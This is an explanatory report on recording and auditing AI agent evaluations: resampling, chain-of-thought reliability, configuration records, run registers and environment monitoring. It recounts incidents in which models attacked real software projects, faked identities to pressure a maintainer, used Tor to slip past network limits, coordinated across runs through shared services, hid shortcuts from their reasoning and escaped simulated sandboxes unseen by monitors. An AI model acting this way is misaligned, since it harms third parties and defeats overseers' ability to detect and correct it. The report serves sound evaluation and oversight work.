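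Restoring the environment requires a snapshot of the sandbox's disk and running programs, or a starting snapshot and a way to replay every change since. Replaying commands uses fewer resources than taking a snapshot at every step, but it works only if the commands produce the same results each time. Evaluators can't take a snapshot of somebody else's website, so the closest substitute is a saved copy of each response the agent received from it.

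### Resampling

Evaluators who can resume a saved run can also resample it, which means rerunning the model from a chosen point, usually many times and often with edited evidence, to see how its next actions change. A transcript shows only one course of events, so evaluators use resampling to estimate how likely that course was and which information affected it.

Anthropic applied the method to its incident transcripts. Researchers cut a transcript at a point of interest, added or altered evidence (for example, by adding security certificate details to a tool response), and had the model continue. A judge model then classified each continuation by whether the model still took the harmful action. When the continuation took several steps, another Claude model simulated the tool responses.

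One of the transcripts came from an internal research model that had broken into other companies' systems. It stopped attacking one of them when it recognized the company's name, which looks reassuring in the transcript. Anthropic resampled from that point, letting each continuation run for up to ten actions, and the model rarely stopped:

| Change before resampling | Continuations in which the model backed off |
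|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company made to look fictitious | 0% |
| Reasoning begins with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Reasoning begins by asserting that the internet is simulated | 0% |
| Reasoning begins by asserting that the situation is real | 100% |

The company's name mattered, since the model never stopped when the company looked fictitious, but the original outcome was mostly luck. Anthropic doesn't know how long the attack would otherwise have lasted, because it doesn't know how correlated the model's decisions are. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each block of ten actions, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions (1 − 0.945¹⁰) and an 82% chance within 300. If its decisions are strongly correlated, it might never stop.

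Resampling Mythos 5 showed that what the model wrote could change without a change in what it did. The continuations began where the model was about to commit to uploading a malicious software package. Evidence that the internet was real raised the share in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of continuations with or without that evidence. Only an unambiguous line stating that the host was live on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of continuations.

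Claude Opus 4.7 responded instead to evidence about permission. It had already written that its target was a real website, and adding a domain registration record that showed a years-old business barely changed how often it engaged with the site (69% before, 67% after). A banner stating that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and a note from the operator cut it to zero. The model had apparently assumed that it had permission, and testing only whether it knew the target was real could not have revealed that assumption.

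The position of a message mattered as well as its content. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, it stopped in 90% of continuations if the reminder came last in the context, but in only 40% if three of the model's own turns followed it. Resampling from a log that has all the right messages in the wrong order would therefore give misleading results.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used a related method to investigate a July 2026 incident in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the compaction summary instead of individual messages, making up to 16 edits indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four edits, when asked, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful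 and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 edits.

The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack. It still attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%), but with so few samples the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

Resampling also has weaknesses. The model inherits everything it did before the chosen point, so it may continue a harmful course that it would not have started. The edit can also have side effects. In the table above, the model stopped more often after a neutral opening statement than after no statement, so a comparison needs a neutral edit as well as an untouched transcript. Anthropic is more confident in differences between conditions than in any single rate, because a judge model's errors affect both conditions.

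A model may also notice that tool responses are made up. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of these experiments because it recognized the simulation too often to trust the results. A restored sandbox would be more realistic, but some runs are too dangerous to continue with working tools. The AISI team executed none of the tool calls in its follow-up experiments.

### Faults in the chain of thought

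The response often includes a chain of thought. This has several known faults as a record of why the model acted, so it is safer not to take it at face value, even though it reads like a direct account.

Some providers return only a summary of the reasoning, written by another model. According to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*, AISI found that the summarizer for Mythos 5 refused partway through the July incident. It wrote that it would not assist with plans involving social engineering or account compromise, and later resumed. AISI took the refusal as evidence that the underlying reasoning was deceptive, but for that stretch the log contained the refusal instead of a summary.

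An agent log can label each passage as original reasoning, a summary, a refusal or missing, much as flight test recorders insert marked filler words when the sensors supply no data. Järviniemi and colleagues had the full reasoning from every model they studied in their later investigation. Evaluators without that access should say that they worked from summaries.

Even a complete record of a model's reasoning can be a poor guide to what the model would conclude from the same evidence in another setting. In July 2026, Anthropic reported, based on what its models had written, that they appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September the company withdrew that interpretation and said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis.

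Part of the new evidence came from showing separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool response from its run, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the responses came from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly treated the evidence it saw as real at only 1% of actions, described it as simulated at 72%, and didn't address whether it was real at 27%. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the copies had to answer that question and the original model didn't. But when the original model did take a position, it almost always described the evidence as simulated.

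Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards carrying on, and found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. Questioning the model afterwards didn't settle the matter, because its answers depended on how the questions were worded. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers normally and in 27% when told that its operators would not read the reply.

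Models can also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tracked this for AISI in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026). They gave models maths problems and prevented them from writing out any working, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous limit of about six minutes. Recent models are also better at following instructions to leave specified content out of their reasoning, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models leave content out uninstructed.

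The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links reasoning without written steps to better base models and some architectural changes. It also finds that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, can give a model more control over what it writes.

### What happens when training penalizes the reasoning

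Training can damage the chain of thought more directly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning. According to the report's figures, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

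An evaluator who counted suspicious phrases would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half. If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1). Mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant in a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. Dragan and Popa (2026) give this result in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

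Other developers have accidentally exposed reasoning to training. The forum post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* draws on Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which disclosed that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought for Claude Mythos to the reward function. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Exposure does less damage than a deliberate penalty if the reasoning has little effect on the reward, but an outside evaluator can't tell from a log how much damage it did. Any such disclosure by the developer therefore belongs with the evaluation results.

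### Why keep the reasoning

Actions are also becoming harder to interpret, which weakens the case for recording them alone. 凤凰网 reports an AISI experiment in which models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused, and they don't show that a monitor reading the reasoning would have caught the undetected attempts.

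Older evidence suggests that it often does. *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI's 2025 study of coding agents, found that a model reading the chain of thought could catch cheating far more effectively than one that saw only actions and outputs. The monitor could be weaker than the agent, as when GPT-4o monitored o3-mini. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) accept that this kind of monitoring misses some misbehaviour and may not last, but they recommend investing in it alongside other methods and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

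In the Anthropic incidents, a log of actions alone would have missed how the reasoning of Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 differed. Both models attacked real systems, and their tool calls alone would suggest the same fault. But Opus 4.7 wrote that the target was real and treated it as part of the exercise, while Mythos 5 explained away signs that it was on the real internet. The researchers needed to know this to decide which evidence to edit when they resampled each run. Anthropic withdrew its first interpretation, but it still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than resampling or readings of a model's internal activity, because researchers have the most experience interpreting the first two.

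The reasoning is much better evidence that a model took a shortcut than that it didn't. If the model plans to copy the answer and then makes a tool call that copies it, that is strong evidence of a shortcut. Reasoning that mentions no shortcut is weaker evidence of honesty the more often the model cheats without mentioning it. Suppose a model takes shortcuts in 10% of runs and honest runs never mention any. With Google's figure from the start of training, about 1.2% of the runs that mention no shortcut would contain one. With the figure from the end, 3.9% would, and a reviewer could not see the increase in those transcripts.

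## Recording which system was tested

Even a complete set of requests and responses doesn't identify the system that produced it. The same transcript could come from a sandbox with plenty of memory or one close to its limit, and from a full-precision model or a compressed copy. Flight test recordings have a similar weakness, because they consist largely of binary numbers that an analyst can't interpret without knowing which sensor produced each one and on what scale.

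### A recording that carries its own description

The IRIG 106 telemetry standard solves this by placing the description inside the recording. Its Chapter 10 defines a file as a series of packets, each holding one type of data. According to *Data File Interpretation*, a programmer's guide to these files, the first packet must contain a setup record in the Telemetry Attributes Transfer Standard (TMATS) format.

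Each later packet has a header that includes a channel number, which software looks up in the setup record to identify the data's source. Suppose a packet from channel 12 contains the ten-bit value 614. If channel 12 is the ±0.5 g accelerometer from the earlier example, with 0 as the bottom of its range and 1,023 as the top, the reading is about +0.1 g. If engineers fitted the ±2 g sensor instead, the same value means +0.4 g, and an analyst with only the value couldn't tell which reading is right.

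The setup packet's header also gives the edition of the standard. Each edition describes only the latest layout of each data type, so anyone decoding an old file may need an old edition. This field was added in 2007. Before then, its position was unused and had to contain zero, so a zero there identifies an older file. A setup packet can be 256 times as large as an ordinary one, and a long description can continue in further packets.

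The same record configures the recorder, so engineers don't have to maintain a separate description. The Range Commanders Council's *IRIG 106 Chapter 10 Programmers' Handbook* (2020) includes example programs that decode a setup record and list a file's channels.

A setup record can still be wrong. If a technician swaps two cables, the record will describe the planned wiring, but the data file will contain roll rate under the label for pitch rate. Engineers have to apply a known input to each sensor to detect the swap.

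### The configuration record

An agent log can begin with a configuration record that describes the model, settings, software and environment. Published scores often lack this information. In early September 2026, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released major models within a week. Marie (2026) complained in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that the models' coding scores were hard to compare because they came with very little information about the set-up, scaffold, prompts, tools or sampling.

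The table separates declared settings, which are what the evaluator asked for, from measured ones, which are what the evaluator observed.

| Item | Declared | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider and dated snapshot | Version identifier in each response; fingerprint of the weights if available |
| Sampling and reasoning | Temperature, reasoning level, reply limit | Tokens used in each call |
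| Safeguards | Which filters are on | Response to a request that a filter should block |
| Scaffold and tools | Version numbers | Fingerprint of the installed code |
| Container | Image name | Digest of the image that ran |
| Processor and memory | Guaranteed amount and upper limit | Peak use; processes killed |
| Budgets | Time and token limits | Time and tokens spent |
| Network policy | Permitted addresses | Test connections from inside the sandbox |
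| Benchmark and grader | Version and task list | Fingerprint of the files; grade given to a known correct answer |

Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. A container image is the packaged software from which the sandbox starts, and its name can refer to different contents after an update. The digest is a number calculated from the contents, so it changes whenever they do. Memory needs two figures because a container may be guaranteed one amount but allowed to use more, up to a limit at which the operating system kills its processes.

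Safeguards belong in the record because they affect how often a model refuses. The network test is necessary because evaluators have wrongly believed that runs were offline.

The grader's passing mark is also a setting. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Hu, 2026) rescored published runs from eight benchmarks. On ALE-Bench, a set of programming contest problems, the top ten models had different contest scores but tied when graded only on whether they matched the median human.

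Where the declared and measured columns disagree, the score applies to the measured configuration. A harness can fill in most of the declared column automatically from the file that starts the run, as TMATS does for a recorder. The measured column takes more work because someone has to write each check.

### How far the settings move a score

Scores vary even when nobody changes a setting, so any effect has to be distinguished from that variation. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) reports 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two scaffolds. A score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run chosen. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero, where the model should always pick its top-scoring token. If two agents' scores each have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference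 between them has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points (1.5 × √2), so a gap of up to four points could easily be due to chance.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured how computing resources affect benchmark scores. Engineers ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six resource allocations on Google's Kubernetes service. The score was 6 points higher with the most resources than with the least, which is often more than the gap between leading models.

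Each task comes with a specification of the resources it should need. Allowing containers up to three times that amount cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the small rise in score was well within chance (p = 0.40). Many of the runs that avoided these errors presumably failed anyway. Resources beyond three times the specification helped agents solve problems they couldn't solve before, according to ZenML's summary of the study, *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026).

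As with token limits, the right allocation depends on what the benchmark should measure. A tight limit favours agents that use few resources, while a generous one also rewards agents that install large packages and try brute force. Anthropic recommends reporting the allocation and being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below three points until evaluators have documented and matched their configurations. Scores may also depend on the time of day, perhaps because a busy service replies more slowly and leaves the agent less time for the task.

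Network policy can affect scores more than hardware. When Cursor restricted access to project history and the internet on SWE-bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench Verified, the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

Cursor also found that Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63% of its successful runs. Counting those runs as failures would have given a score of about 32%, less than half the model's score under the restrictions. Unless other leaks remained, the model could solve many of those problems without looking up the fix. Relabelling runs afterwards is therefore a poor substitute for rerunning them under the right policy.

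Kapoor's team found a 36-point gap between two scaffolds on CORE-Bench, but three more recent studies of coding agents found much smaller gaps. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared vendors' own scaffolds with a neutral one on private tasks. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Golev, 2026) tested three open-source scaffolds on part of Terminal-Bench Pro. *Claude Code vs. a 100-line harness* (Dickson, 2026) reports a Shandong University study of Claude Code and two alternatives.

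| Study | Models and tasks | Difference in success | Difference in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arjmandi | Opus 4.8, 80 tasks | Vendor's scaffold 1.25 points lower (95% interval −10.0 to +7.5) | Neutral scaffold 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task |
| Arjmandi | GPT-5.5, 80 tasks | Vendor's scaffold 1.25 points higher (−4.4 to +6.9) | Neutral scaffold 1.2 times as much |
| Golev | Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, 50 tasks | 0 to 8 points | Up to 40 times the tokens per solved task |
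| Shandong University | Five models, nearly 500 tasks | Simplest and most elaborate equivalent to within 5 points; the third worse | Up to threefold |

In the Shandong study, switching scaffolds changed whether an agent succeeded on a median of 13% of the 45 hardest tasks. Rerunning the agent with the same scaffold also changed the outcome on a median of 13%, so it is risky to credit a scaffold with a small gain seen in one run.

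Leaving the scaffold out of the record is still risky, because it has a large effect on cost and because large differences in opposite directions can average out to a small one. With Opus 4.8, Anthropic's scaffold did 9.0 points worse than the neutral one on 61 repository tasks but 23.7 points better on 19 contest problems. Arjmandi chose that split after seeing the data, so the result needs replicating. The three studies also compared working, general-purpose scaffolds, and a scaffold poorly suited to the model or task could do far worse.

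The benchmark also changes as people find faults in it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. On SWE-bench Verified, Hu found that neighbouring agents in the top ten differ in score by less than the errors in the tests. Scores from before and after a repair aren't comparable, and nobody can tell them apart without the benchmark's version number.

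### Why a model's name is not enough

The first row of the configuration record is the hardest to verify. A short model name is often an alias that the provider occasionally moves to a newer version. A dated snapshot name avoids this, but it still records only the version the provider meant to serve.

The provider may save money by running a compressed copy of the model, in which each weight (a number the model learned in training) is stored in fewer bits. A fault in the serving software can alter the output. A routing service, which passes requests on to other companies' models, may substitute a cheaper model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) adds that an attacker may tamper with the text, and warns that even a high-quality response doesn't reliably show which model wrote it.

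Evaluators can send the same test prompts before and after an evaluation and compare the answers. This might reveal a large change in the system, but ordinary variation in the answers would hide a small one.

Checks on the model's internal numbers are far more sensitive. Before choosing each token, a model calculates a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, use these scores as a fingerprint. They ran short token sequences through small Llama and Qwen models, altered the models in various ways, and added up the differences between the logits:

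| Change | Smallest distance, Llama | Smallest distance, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None, apart from normal GPU variation (largest distance) | 4 | 11 |
| One step of further training | 471 | 1,090 |
| Compression to 8 bits | 3,499 | 8,746 |
| A different model from the same family | 329,096 | 643,719 |

A threshold of 15 to 20 separates the unchanged models from the others. To stop a provider from running the right model only when someone is checking, the user hides three test tokens at random positions in an encrypted prompt and compares their logits with stored values. A provider could skip a few of the other tokens and usually go undetected, but it would save very little computation. The encryption is slow, and the fingerprint tests covered models of up to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

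Other methods work without the encryption. *DiFR*, a method for auditing providers of models with public weights, detects 4-bit compression almost perfectly within 300 tokens of output. It also identifies sampling errors and simulated software bugs. *TOPLOC* stores 258 bytes for every 32 new tokens and, in tests, detected changes to prompts and numerical precision without errors.

All of these require the verifier to have the weights or trusted reference values calculated from them. An outside evaluator testing a closed model usually has neither.

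### Proving which weights produced a response

FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026, lets a provider prove which weights it used without revealing them. It uses a zkSNARK, a compact cryptographic proof that shows someone carried out a computation correctly and discloses nothing about the secret inputs. Anthropic tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters.

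The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint tied to one exact set of weights. This takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests, according to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026). The provider then answers each request as usual and afterwards generates a proof that the committed weights produced the output, which the evaluator checks against the commitment. A provider that had quietly switched to a compressed copy could not produce a valid proof, because the compressed weights would not match the fingerprint.

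Checking takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. Generating the proof is much more expensive:

| Quantity | Llama 4 Maverick on one Nvidia H100 GPU |
|---|---|
| Speed when proving 24 requests together | About 110 tokens per second |
| Speed when proving one request | About 17 tokens per second |
| Size of the proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| GPU time compared with running the model normally | 70 to 95 times |

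This is still a great improvement on the only earlier proof for the same model, which took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*).

Evaluators could reduce the GPU time needed by asking for proofs of only a random sample of responses. In an evaluation with 6,000 requests, proving 60 responses (1%) would add 70 to 95% to the normal GPU time. If the provider had substituted another model in 5% of its responses, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one substituted response (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The provider must send every response before it learns which ones the evaluator chose. This is feasible because FlashProve generates its proofs after the model has responded.

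The main obstacle to using FlashProve in agent evaluations is its limit of 1,024 tokens of context per request. An agent that adds 500 tokens per step would exceed that at its third step. For now, an evaluator could use it to check short test prompts sent to the same service, but that would not prove which model handled the agent's own requests.

Proving that the right weights produced the logits doesn't prove that the provider sampled from them fairly during decoding, the step that turns logits into text. Pal and colleagues point out that a provider sampling at a temperature above zero could choose any token with a non-zero probability and say it came up by chance. *DiFR* deals with this by having both sides use the same random seed. Running at temperature zero also removes most of the provider's freedom, but the agent might then behave differently from the version people use.

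The software also needs auditing. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve exists as a paper, a version in the proof language Lean, and the code that runs. Anthropic doesn't guarantee that the three match, so someone has to compare them by hand. The fast verifier gave the same result as a slower one written in Lean on every test proof.

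Even a perfect proof of this kind would verify only one row of the configuration record. An outside evaluator could confirm that it tested the same model customers receive, but the provider could still use different filters or hidden instructions for the evaluator than for customers.

### A register of every run

A score also depends on which runs the evaluator leaves out. Suppose an evaluator starts 200 runs, of which 100 pass, 70 fail and 30 stop early because the sandbox crashed or time ran out. The pass rate depends on what happens to those 30:

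| Treatment of the 30 aborted runs | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Drop them | 100 / 170 = 58.8% |
| Grade whatever they had produced, of which 8 pass | 108 / 200 = 54.0% |
| Count them as failures | 100 / 200 = 50.0% |

The figure of eight passes is realistic. In Arjmandi's study, 22 of the 81 runs that hit the time limit (27%) had already produced a passing patch.

More generally, if an evaluator drops a fraction *d* of runs and reports a pass rate *p* for the rest, the pass rate for all the runs lies between (1 − *d*)*p* and (1 − *d*)*p* + *d*. In this example, it is between 50% and 65%, depending on how the aborted runs would have ended. A reader can calculate this range only if the evaluator reports how many runs it started.

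Missing tasks have the same effect. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure trouble. Depending on the results for the other 23, each model's score on the full benchmark could fall anywhere within a 4.6-point range, which is enough to reorder models with similar scores.

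Dropping aborted runs does no harm if the cause has nothing to do with the agent, such as a power cut. The cause of many crashes is less clear. If a sandbox runs out of memory, the evaluator may have given it too little, or the agent may have loaded a huge file without checking its size. If the evaluator drops all such runs, a careless agent gets a better score than it deserves, and the advantage grows with the number of crashes it causes.

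Selectively rerunning tasks can raise a score even more. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would appear to score 75% if the evaluator reran each failure once and kept the second result. Publishing only the best of several full evaluations has a smaller effect. If repeated evaluations of the same agent have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, publishing the best of five raises the expected score by about 1.7 points.

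A register of every run prevents most of this. The harness has to create each entry before the run starts, because a run that crashes while starting may leave no log. Each entry needs a number, the configuration record, the purpose of the run, how it ended, whether the evaluator counted it, and the reason for any exclusion. Numbering the entries consecutively makes a deleted one visible. Similarly, according to *Data File Interpretation*, Chapter 10 recorders sending data over a network transmit index packets that are meaningless to the receiver, just so the sequence numbers have no gaps.

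Evaluators may start many runs only to debug the harness. To avoid confusing readers when these runs are published, evaluators can label them as trials, provided they do so before seeing the result. They should also set the rule for excluding crashed runs beforehand, since an evaluator who already knows the scores may find it easier to justify excluding a crashed run that hurts the preferred model.

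Arjmandi's study reports that 792 of its 800 planned runs received a grade, so readers can calculate that the missing eight could shift the overall pass rate by at most one percentage point. Its cost data have a larger gap, because 58 runs on the Anthropic account left no record of usage. With Opus 4.8, the neutral scaffold could have cost anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3 times as much per solved task as the other scaffold, depending on which one those runs used, so the data don't show which was cheaper.

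## Recording what the agent did to its environment

The configuration record describes the environment at the start of a run. The agent then changes that environment, and the transcript covers only some of the changes. For example, if the agent repairing the login system installs a missing software package, the transcript shows the command and a few lines of output ending in a success message. But the installer may also have contacted several servers, written hundreds of files, run the package's setup script, and left a program running in the background.

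Evaluators can record such effects where they happen instead of relying on what a command prints. Six channels cover most of them:

| Channel | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processes and system calls | Programs started by other programs | The purpose of an action | A very large number of events |
| File changes | Edits that print nothing | Files the agent only read | Storage for changed files |
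| Network connections | Contact with outside systems | Encrypted contents | Low, unless the evaluator decrypts traffic |
| Database state | Wrong or extra changes | Records the agent only viewed | A copy or change log for every run |
| Outside accounts | Messages, posts and purchases | Accounts the evaluator doesn't know about | Help from the company that runs the service |
| Services shared between runs | Material that one run leaves for another | Sharing through outside websites | Separate credentials for every run |

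### Processes and files

To open a file, start another program or use the network, a program has to send a request, called a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A recorder in the kernel logs what each program did, regardless of what it printed. In the example above, the log would list the package's setup script as a separate process started by the installer.

On Linux, recorders of this kind often use eBPF, a feature that runs small programs inside the kernel whenever a chosen event occurs. *AgentSight* (2025) describes a system that uses eBPF to monitor agents without changing their code. It captures kernel events and the traffic between the agent and its model, then links effects to the model exchanges that led to them.

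A record of the agent's actions is hard to use unless it links each change to the model response that led to it. A single software build can open thousands of files, and a reviewer may want to know why one of them changed. One way to make the link is to trace each process back through its parent processes to the agent's original command.

*AgentSight*'s measured overhead is less than 3%, which would add less than 18 minutes to a ten-hour run. Storing and searching the events takes additional resources. Even a small slowdown can matter if the agent has a strict time limit, so evaluators should use the recorder for all the runs they compare or for none of them.

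The type of sandbox affects where the recorder can go. Containers share the host machine's kernel, so a recorder on the host can log the processes inside them. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so the host can observe little more than its disk and network traffic. To log its processes, evaluators usually have to put the recorder inside the virtual machine, where the agent may be able to reach it.

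The simplest way to record changes to files is to compare the disk before and after the run. Container software makes this easy because it stores changes in a separate layer on top of the original image. The comparison will show an edited test file even if the command that edited it printed nothing, but it will miss a file that the agent created and then deleted.

It also won't show what the agent read. Opus 4 read later commits on SWE-bench Verified, and doing so would not by itself have changed the project's files. A log of system calls would show that git opened its storage files, but git packs many commits into one file, so the log might not show which commits the agent read. The transcript is the better record here because it contains the git command and its output.

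### Networks and databases

The simplest network record lists the time, destination address and amount of data for each connection. At 200 bytes per entry, the record of a run with 10,000 connections would take up only about 2 MB. Evaluators can also log the domain names that programs look up, such as github.com, since many sites may share one address.

Most internet traffic is encrypted, so neither record shows what the agent sent. To read the contents, evaluators can route traffic through a proxy, a server that decrypts each request, logs it, and encrypts it again before passing it on. But some programs don't work through such a proxy, and the logs are much larger and contain passwords that the evaluator has to protect.

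Similarly, evaluators can record a database's final state or its history of changes. Suppose an airline agent refunds a customer twice, notices the mistake and reverses one refund. Comparing the database before and after the run shows a single refund, but a change log, which many databases can keep, shows all three changes in order.

Neither shows which customers' records the agent looked at. To check whether the agent respected people's privacy, the evaluator also has to log every query. If the customers are real, that log would itself contain personal data.

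### Outside accounts and shared services

Evaluators can't add logging to a website that someone else runs, but they can give the agent accounts they control and download the activity history later, if the company keeps one. An account that the agent registers for itself is harder to trace, because the evaluators may not know it exists and the sandbox's records may be the only evidence of it. A simulated copy of the website avoids this problem but is less realistic.

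Agents in separate sandboxes can also exchange information through any package server, cache or disk the sandboxes share. OpenAI researchers said that agents involved in a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face had used an internal package manager as a message board for weeks, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. In the log of any one run, this might look like ordinary uploads and downloads. Evaluators can connect one run's uploads to another's downloads only if the shared service records which run made each request, and the easiest way to ensure that is to give each run its own credentials.

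### The AISI incident of July 2026

The July 2026 incident at AISI, in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, shows how these channels work in practice. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent has to solve a security challenge. Seven models made 122 runs in virtual machines isolated from AISI's other systems.

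AISI had given the agents open internet access, partly so they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure what the models could do without them.

Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, some of them directed at real people and organisations. The actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs:

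| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. But AISI says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on people's vigilance. A timeline from AISI's technical report, reproduced by the software developer Willison (2026), covers 34.5 hours of the agent's activity.

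The out-of-scope activity started on 25 July, but nothing built to watch the evaluation raised an alarm. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving one of the test systems through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert it had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines.

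Discovery also depended on the agent's choice to use Tor, which it did to get around some network restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the software project. If the agent had managed to do the same things over an ordinary connection, the traffic might not have stood out, because AISI expected its agents to use the internet. The alert led the team to one run. AISI established the full extent of the problem by reviewing all 122 runs, using automated scans of the transcripts and manual analysis by experts.

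A basic list of connections would have been of limited help, because downloading a tool from GitHub and posting a comment there both produce encrypted traffic to the same site. To tell them apart, AISI would have needed a proxy that could read the requests. A stricter option was to allow downloads from approved sources and block everything else.

During the incident, agents also shared material between runs. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. This matters for the scores as well as for safety, because the *p*^*k* formula for repeated success assumes that attempts are independent, and they aren't if one agent starts with what another left behind. Fresh sandboxes would not have prevented this, because the material was on a public website.

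A week before the alert, AISI had described a similar incident in an earlier cyber evaluation, which an accidental misconfiguration had made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which triggered a security alert. In that case too, general security monitoring detected activity that the evaluation's designers had not anticipated.

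After the July incident, AISI searched its archive for other cases. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts, containing nearly four million messages, at the time of publication.

### Anthropic's search of its transcripts

AISI knew that its agents had internet access. Anthropic's agents also had access because their test environments were misconfigured, but Anthropic believed they did not, and the agents were told so in their prompts. This mistaken belief made Anthropic's past incidents much harder to find.

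Anthropic first scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts from cyber evaluations in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. It found three incidents and disclosed them on 30 July. To save time, it had an AI agent do the search, and the agent missed a set of transcripts from other runs that also had internet access.

Staff came across that set in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. When they scanned it, they found a fourth incident. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and had happened about seven months earlier, in January.

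Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. These included many evaluations unrelated to hacking, as well as training environments and sub-agents' logs. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. In the second stage, Claude reviewed every flagged transcript and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

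The four incidents comprised seven runs, so Claude reviewed about 1.3 million transcripts for each run. The search was so large partly because text is a poor indicator of network access. A web address in a transcript may come from a software manual or an invented scenario. A command can also contact a server without printing its address, so a text search for addresses would miss the connection.

With a direct record of network connections, the evaluator could have compared each run's actual connections with the permitted ones. In an evaluation that is supposed to be offline, the record should show only connections to known services, such as the model itself. Someone could then examine any run that connected to another public address. This check would also have found the runs that the search missed, provided their connections were recorded too.

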